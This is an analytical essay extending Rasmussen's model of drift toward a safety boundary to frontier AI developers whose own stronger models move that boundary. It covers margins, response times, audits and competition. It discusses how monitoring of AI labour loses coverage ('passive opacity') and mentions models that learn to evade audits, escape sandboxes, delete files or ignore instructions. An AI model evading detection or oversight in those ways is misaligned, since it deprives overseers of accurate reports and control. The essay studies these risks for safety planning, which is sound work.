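Rasmussen's best-known figure shows practice moving while the safety boundary stays fixed. At a frontier developer the boundary can move too, because a stronger model can make a previously safe practice unsafe. Rasmussen had fast-changing industries in mind, and there is a good case that his model already covers this one, so a new model of drift may not be necessary.

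### The case for leaving it alone

Rasmussen started by observing that technology was changing very fast in fields such as shipping and manufacturing, while management changed more slowly and law more slowly still. He quoted Savage and Appleton's remark about "second generation management applied to fifth generation technology". He considered these unequal time lags a problem in their own right, and thought that anyone modelling risk had to study how the levels affect one another while the technology is changing.

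Rasmussen found examples in accidents to supertankers and roll-on/roll-off ferries. Ships were changing quickly, but designers and shipyards relied on established practice, and captains had to learn by doing, with too little guidance. Rasmussen judged all of this inadequate during such rapid change. A shipyard could produce an unsafe ship without lowering its standards, by building a new kind of ship the way it had built the old kind.

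Rasmussen's boundary can also move when the people near it have done nothing, because it depends on defences that other teams maintain. If the night shift disables an alarm, the day shift has less room for error.

One could add that only the distance to the boundary matters, not whether the operating point or the boundary moves. A frontier developer also causes the shift itself by choosing to train a stronger model, often under the kind of cost pressure that Rasmussen described. Rasmussen's model needs no moving boundary if the operating point includes the choice of AI model. Each point would then represent both a way of working and the AI model to which staff apply it. A developer that trained a stronger AI model but kept its old procedures would be drifting toward a fixed boundary, as in Rasmussen's original model.

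*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also favours keeping the older ideas, rejecting the assumption that AI is so novel that engineers must reinvent safety. It argues that a good score on AUC, a common measure of a model's performance, describes only one component, whereas safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and machines around it. An accident can therefore happen even when every component works as specified. The paper also finds that the conditions that preceded earlier disasters, such as permanent rush and a culture of "no bad news", are widespread in information technology.

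The objection is geometrically correct, because anyone can turn a moving boundary into a fixed one by adding the AI model to the description of the operating point. But Cook and Rasmussen call the original model descriptive, meaning that it represents how organisations behave without prescribing what they should do, and some descriptions are more useful than others. The staff who run evaluations usually don't decide when to train the next AI model, so for them the boundary moves even when their own practices stay the same. A company could safely use a fixed boundary if it reviewed every new AI model as a change in its own practice, but many existing checks begin only when somebody changes a procedure.

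Rasmussen's model can keep its pressures and boundaries, but it must also include the speed at which the safety boundary itself moves.

### A margin that can shrink from either side

Let b be the position of the safety boundary and x the position of the operating point, with higher values of x standing for riskier practice. The margin is then:

m = b − x

In ordinary drift, x rises, but when a stronger model moves the boundary inward, b falls while x stays the same. Suppose a developer starts with b at 40 and x at 28, in invented units, which gives it a margin of 12.

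| | Change each month | Margin after 3 months | What happens if staff then hold practice steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift | x rises by 2 | 6 | The margin stays at 6 |
| Moving boundary | b falls by 2 | 6 | The margin is gone at month 6 |
| Both | x rises by 1 and b falls by 2 | 3 | The margin is gone halfway through month 5 |

After three months, a developer with ordinary drift and one with a moving boundary have the same margin, which is the basis for the objection that only distance matters. But holding practice steady from then on stops only the first developer's margin from shrinking, because the second developer's boundary is still approaching.

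When the boundary moves, the developer must tighten its practice by 2 units every month to keep its current margin. It could also slow the boundary's movement by training stronger models less often. People outside the company can move the boundary outward, for instance by repairing software flaws before a model can exploit them. Safety campaigns are of limited use because they only restore the old standard.

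Staff may also misjudge their margin. If they still believe b is 40 after it has fallen to 34, they will think the margin is 12 when it is 6. Their error grows by 2 units a month, although nothing in their own work has changed to make them suspicious.

A developer has a separate margin for each way its models could cause serious harm, and it becomes unsafe once any of these margins runs out. If its margin is 12 units for biological weapons but 5 for hacking, and both boundaries approach at 2 units a month, it has two and a half months before the hacking margin is gone. If defences against a hazard improve at least as fast as the danger grows, b stays where it is or rises, and Rasmussen's original model is enough for that hazard.

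### How much margin a slow response needs

When the boundary moves gradually, a developer can keep up if it revises its practice before the margin runs out. Its response time runs from the change in capability to the moment when a revised procedure is in force. If v is the speed at which the margin shrinks and T is the response time, the developer stays safe only if

m > v × T

With a margin of 12 units and a boundary approaching at 2 units a month, the developer will run out of margin in six months. If a revision takes nine months, the developer will work unsafely for the last three. By the end, the boundary will lie 6 units inside its practice, so the revision must tighten practice by more than 6 units to restore any margin.

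A developer that takes nine months to respond must start with a margin of more than 18 units, keep the boundary's speed below about 1.3 units a month, or respond faster. Suppose the nine months consist of two to notice the change, one to decide what to do, four to build a new safeguard and two to install it. If a conditional commitment had led staff to build the safeguard in advance, the response would take five months and the safeguard would be in place in time.

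If models keep improving, the developer has to keep revising its safeguards. If the safety margin shrinks by 2 units a month, a revision every nine months must add back 18 units. If each revision adds only 10, the margin ends every cycle 8 units smaller than the one before, even though the company can truthfully report that it strengthened its safeguards each time.

The calculation also assumes a constant speed. If the boundary moves by 2 units a month for three months and then by 4 units a month, the margin of 12 lasts four and a half months. AISI's revised doubling time for hacking tasks gives developers reason to expect such changes in speed.

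Control engineers have long studied such delays. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* treats accidents as failures of control and explains that time lags limit how fast and how fully a controller can correct a disturbance. When an action takes effect late, the controller has to predict the need for it. A developer with a moving boundary needs the feedback that Rasmussen recommended, but it also has to forecast how capable its models will be when a new procedure takes effect.

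Delays are longest at the top. At 2 units a month, a regulator that took six years to write detailed rules would need a margin of more than 144 units. Leveson notes that organisations commonly deal with such lags by giving control to lower levels, which get information sooner, and that during rapid change those levels may have to add to the rules they receive. At a frontier developer, however, the people who get information soonest also work closest to the launch date, so delegating to them shortens the response time but puts the decision under more cost pressure.

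### When one model moves the boundary too far

A developer cannot respond fast enough if a single model moves the boundary past the operating point. Suppose the margin is again 12 units and a new model moves the boundary inward by 14. The developer is 2 units beyond the boundary as soon as it applies its old practice to the new model. Its staff might notice the next day and fix the procedure within a week, but an accident could happen on the first afternoon. Somebody therefore has to approve the practice before anyone, including the developer's own staff and testers, uses the model.

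Approval should also leave enough margin for what follows, since the boundary will probably continue to move. If J is the sudden shift, the developer needs

m > J + v × T

If changing models cuts the margin by 14 units at once, and the margin then shrinks by 2 units a month, a developer that takes nine months to respond needs a margin of more than 32 units before the change. A developer that checked only for the sudden shift might approve the model with a margin of 15. After the shift it would have 1 unit left, which would last about two weeks.

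Cook and Rasmussen's stable high-risk systems stay safe by moving in small steps, but this doesn't protect an organisation whose safety boundary can suddenly move a long way. A frontier developer therefore cannot safely copy how those systems operate unless it also limits how far each new model shifts the boundary. It might do this by restricting what the model may do at first and lifting the restrictions in stages, so that each shift is smaller.

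To approve a model before use, staff have to estimate J while they still know little about the model. If their best estimate is 14 units but could be off by 6 either way, a cautious developer will plan for 20 and will sometimes hold back a model that was safe. *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005), a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, describes organisations that alternate between going ahead when they should have stopped and stopping when they could have gone ahead. They become careful after an accident, but missed opportunities accumulate until pressure to perform makes them less careful, and another accident follows. The main example is NASA, which suffered from caution as well as haste, since one delayed mission lost its chance to study Halley's comet for at least 76 years.

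A developer may be tempted to abandon its approval step after several holds turn out to be unnecessary. It could instead keep the step and record how far off each estimate of J was. If the estimates improve, it can allow for a smaller error and hold back fewer safe models.

### Competition pushes on both sides

Competition can push a frontier developer's safety practices toward the boundary, as it does a ferry line's. But developers also compete by offering more capable models. Competition can therefore lead a developer to shorten a safety test while also building a more capable model that needs a longer one.

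This limits what good discipline can achieve. Suppose competition makes x rise by 1 unit a month and b fall by 2. A margin of 12 units then lasts four months. If the company ends all slippage among its staff, x stops rising and the margin lasts six months. Two thirds of the monthly loss remains because it comes from the product, not from how carefully people work.

AI differs from other industries here mostly in degree. Competition can lead a ferry owner to buy a larger ship, though it does not make the sea rougher. Rasmussen noted that industrial installations were growing and could cause larger accidents. Leveson adds that a basic discovery took about 30 years to become a product in the early twentieth century, but only two or three by 2004, when Leveson was writing. That left less time to test new systems before people used them.

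Marais describes a similar loop, in which technological advances lead an organisation to concentrate on performance, and better performance encourages further advances. Attention to safety declines, and as change speeds up, understanding of the new dangers falls further behind. Marais was particularly worried about software. Engineers believe that the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software mistook a false signal from the spacecraft's legs for a landing and shut down the engines too soon.

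Competition can also push x back where customers can see a model's faults. Customers pay for reliability, so a developer may lose business if its models delete files or ignore instructions. This pressure is much weaker for dangers that customers never encounter, such as a poorly isolated test environment, or that fall on people who are not customers.

### A safe record is worth less

Marais explains that if managers cut training and inspections after years without an accident, accidents do not increase at once, so the cuts seem harmless. When the boundary moves, a safe record can also mislead people who have cut nothing, because it shows only that their practice was good enough for the models they had.

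Kroll and colleagues give an example from aviation, although they use it to show the effect of commercial pressure. Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 and argued to regulators that its successful performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The tanker's record may have been accurate, but the MAX-8's version of the subsystem differed in important ways, and pilots did not learn of the differences. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

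The example strengthens the case for keeping established safety science, since recognizing Boeing's mistake required no new theory of AI. It also shows why Rasmussen's model should explicitly include a moving boundary. A frontier developer faces this problem every time it replaces an AI model.

Replacing a model can greatly weaken a developer's evidence of safety. If the old model completes a million tasks without a serious failure, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in a million. If the new model might fail up to ten times as often, which is a guess until someone tests it, the same record supports only a limit of about 3 in 100,000. To restore the original limit, the developer needs a million tasks without a serious failure from the new model.

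Some evidence carries over to a stronger model. If a filter reads only what users type, its record may remain useful as long as users make the same kinds of request. A record of the model staying inside a sandbox is less likely to carry over, because it depended on what the model could do. The developer should therefore check whether each piece of evidence depended on the old model's limits.

### Other models of systems that change out of step

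The closest established idea is asynchronous evolution, which Leveson describes and credits to a 1987 work by Leplat. It occurs when one part of a system changes without the necessary changes to other parts. The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, followed a different trajectory from its predecessor but kept the same inertial reference software, which helps determine a rocket's orientation. The rocket was lost on that flight. Similarly, pacemaker designers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming. That assumption no longer held when doctors began giving pacemakers to children, although the device and the procedure had not changed.

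In an older case, high-pressure steam in the first half of the nineteenth century put more strain on boilers than their design could take, and many exploded. Engineers knew a lot about steam engines but little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it, so the safety devices they added did not work. Accident rates fell only when engineers understood boilers better, well after the middle of the century. This precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep up by adding safeguards before understanding the hazard.

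Asynchronous evolution also occurs when one part of a well-designed system deteriorates while the others stay the same, so the idea covers ordinary drift as well as a moving boundary. As a remedy, Leveson asks organisations to watch for changes and report them to whoever controls the affected process. But to work out how far two parts can get out of step before the system becomes unsafe, we also need the margin and the response time.

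Marais's thesis comes closer to a moving boundary. It describes a barrier that limits how much performance an organisation can achieve while remaining thorough enough to be safe. Shrinking resources or changes in the system push this barrier inward, so the organisation has to track the barrier and stay inside it. Safety researchers already had a moving limit in their diagrams two decades ago. However, Marais's barrier describes a trade-off between performance and thoroughness, and does not include a response time.

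In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's diagram into a computer simulation of a safety system under pressure to perform better. The simulation reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen had described in a variety of scenarios. The limit of acceptable performance drifts until the organisation is operating close to the margin, with a very high risk of catastrophic failure. This supports Rasmussen's claim that steady pressure is enough to produce such a result. But the drift begins with pressure on the organisation, so we can learn little from the simulation about a company whose hazard grows because its technology has improved. A natural extension would be to let the hazard grow in the same simulation.

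In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a model in which oversight can become inadequate without anyone relaxing it. It concerns the AI labour that helps to build new AI systems. Cooperative labour makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour makes them harder. The share of uncooperative behaviour that monitors can observe is

observed share = coverage / (coverage + uncovered failures)

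EleutherAI's central estimate is that monitors initially cover half of the kinds of failure. If the number of uncovered kinds doubled while the number covered stayed the same, the share covered would fall to a third. This can happen even if no AI system tries to hide anything. EleutherAI calls the effect "passive opacity". It explains that growing automation makes systems larger, faster and more alien, so existing monitoring methods become less adequate.

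In the full model, coverage also grows, because people and cooperative AI systems keep adding to it, so the observed share falls only modestly in the central case. The uncooperative part of AI labour still rises from 5 per cent to about 25 per cent. It passes 10 per cent, which EleutherAI treats as the start of high risk, when AI does about ten times as much of this work as people do. On a simple extrapolation, this happens about 1.4 years after AI and people do equal amounts. To keep the uncooperative part just under 10 per cent, developers would need to detect and fix misbehaviour three to six times as effectively as EleutherAI assumes.

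The model shows that constant effort can lead to a worsening result under assumptions that are at least plausible, but these figures are not forecasts. EleutherAI holds the developers' policies fixed, so nobody in the model reacts when misbehaviour increases. It also treats all misbehaviour as if it spread to later systems, which it says is not true today, and has only weak evidence for several important parameter values.

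Failure in EleutherAI's model is usually gradual, with no single moment when people hand over control. A developer facing such a failure would need to meet the condition about response time. But EleutherAI acknowledges that the change is gradual partly because of the equations it chose, so its model gives no reason to think that sudden shifts are rare. A developer would still have to approve its safety practice before using each new AI model.

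### Telling drift from a moving boundary

Suppose a developer finds that its safeguards missed 1 per cent of harmful attempts last year and miss 4 per cent now. Its staff may have become careless, or its model may have become harder to control. To find out, the developer can test last year's model and this year's under the same practices, then test one model under each year's practices. The invented figures below give the percentage of harmful attempts that the safeguards miss.

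| Practice | Model | If only practice slipped | If only the boundary moved | If both happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | Last year's | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| This year's | Last year's | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Last year's | This year's | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| This year's | This year's | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Comparing last year with this year shows the same rise, from 1 per cent to 4 per cent, whatever the cause. Finding the cause requires testing each year's practice with the other year's model. If this year's practice does badly even with last year's model, staff have let the practice decline and should restore the old standard. If last year's practice does badly with this year's model, the old standard is no longer good enough.

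The test can also detect progress. If this year's practice misses only 0.3 per cent of attempts with last year's model, the practice has improved. Whether it has improved enough depends on how it performs with this year's model. If last year's practice still misses only 1 per cent with this year's model, greater capability has not weakened that safeguard, though each missed attempt may do more harm.

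Public evidence mainly covers one half of this test. AISI has run different models through the same simulated attacks, which changes the model while holding the conditions fixed. Developers seldom publish the reverse, which would test an older model under today's working habits. Without it, an outsider cannot tell how much slipping standards contributed to a worse result.

EleutherAI similarly recommends that developers preserve their auditing methods and the settings in which they used their models, so that they can run old audits on new models and new audits on old ones. Its model predicts that a newer audit will find more misbehaviour in the same AI model than an older one, and it finds support for this in Anthropic's system cards. If so, the older audit made the AI model look better than it was.

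The developer should use last year's safeguards in half of its trials but judge every trial with the best audit it has now. If it used last year's audit, a new model that had learned to avoid detection would seem harmless, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the boundary had not moved.

The developer also needs enough trials. A safeguard that misses 4 per cent of harmful attempts will miss at most one in about 9 per cent of 100-attempt tests, and could then easily be mistaken for one that misses 1 per cent. Several hundred attempts for each pair would make this mistake unlikely. When the model itself might attack something, staff should run the trials on machines with no connection to real networks.

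Recreating last year's practice is the hardest part. A written policy leaves out what staff actually did, such as how long they spent on each alert or which warnings they dismissed. Routine statistics can also mislead. Krasnovsky warns that common methods of detecting anomalies can confuse a safe trade-off with growing risk when the signals are shares of a whole. For example, the share of staff time that goes to safety reviews might fall from 20 to 15 per cent only because the company has hired more salespeople.

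Logs of individual decisions would be more useful, because a team could use them to handle a sample of new alerts the way it would have last year and compare the results. But a developer can do this only if it kept the logs, the old model and the old monitoring software, starting before it knew whether anything had gone wrong.
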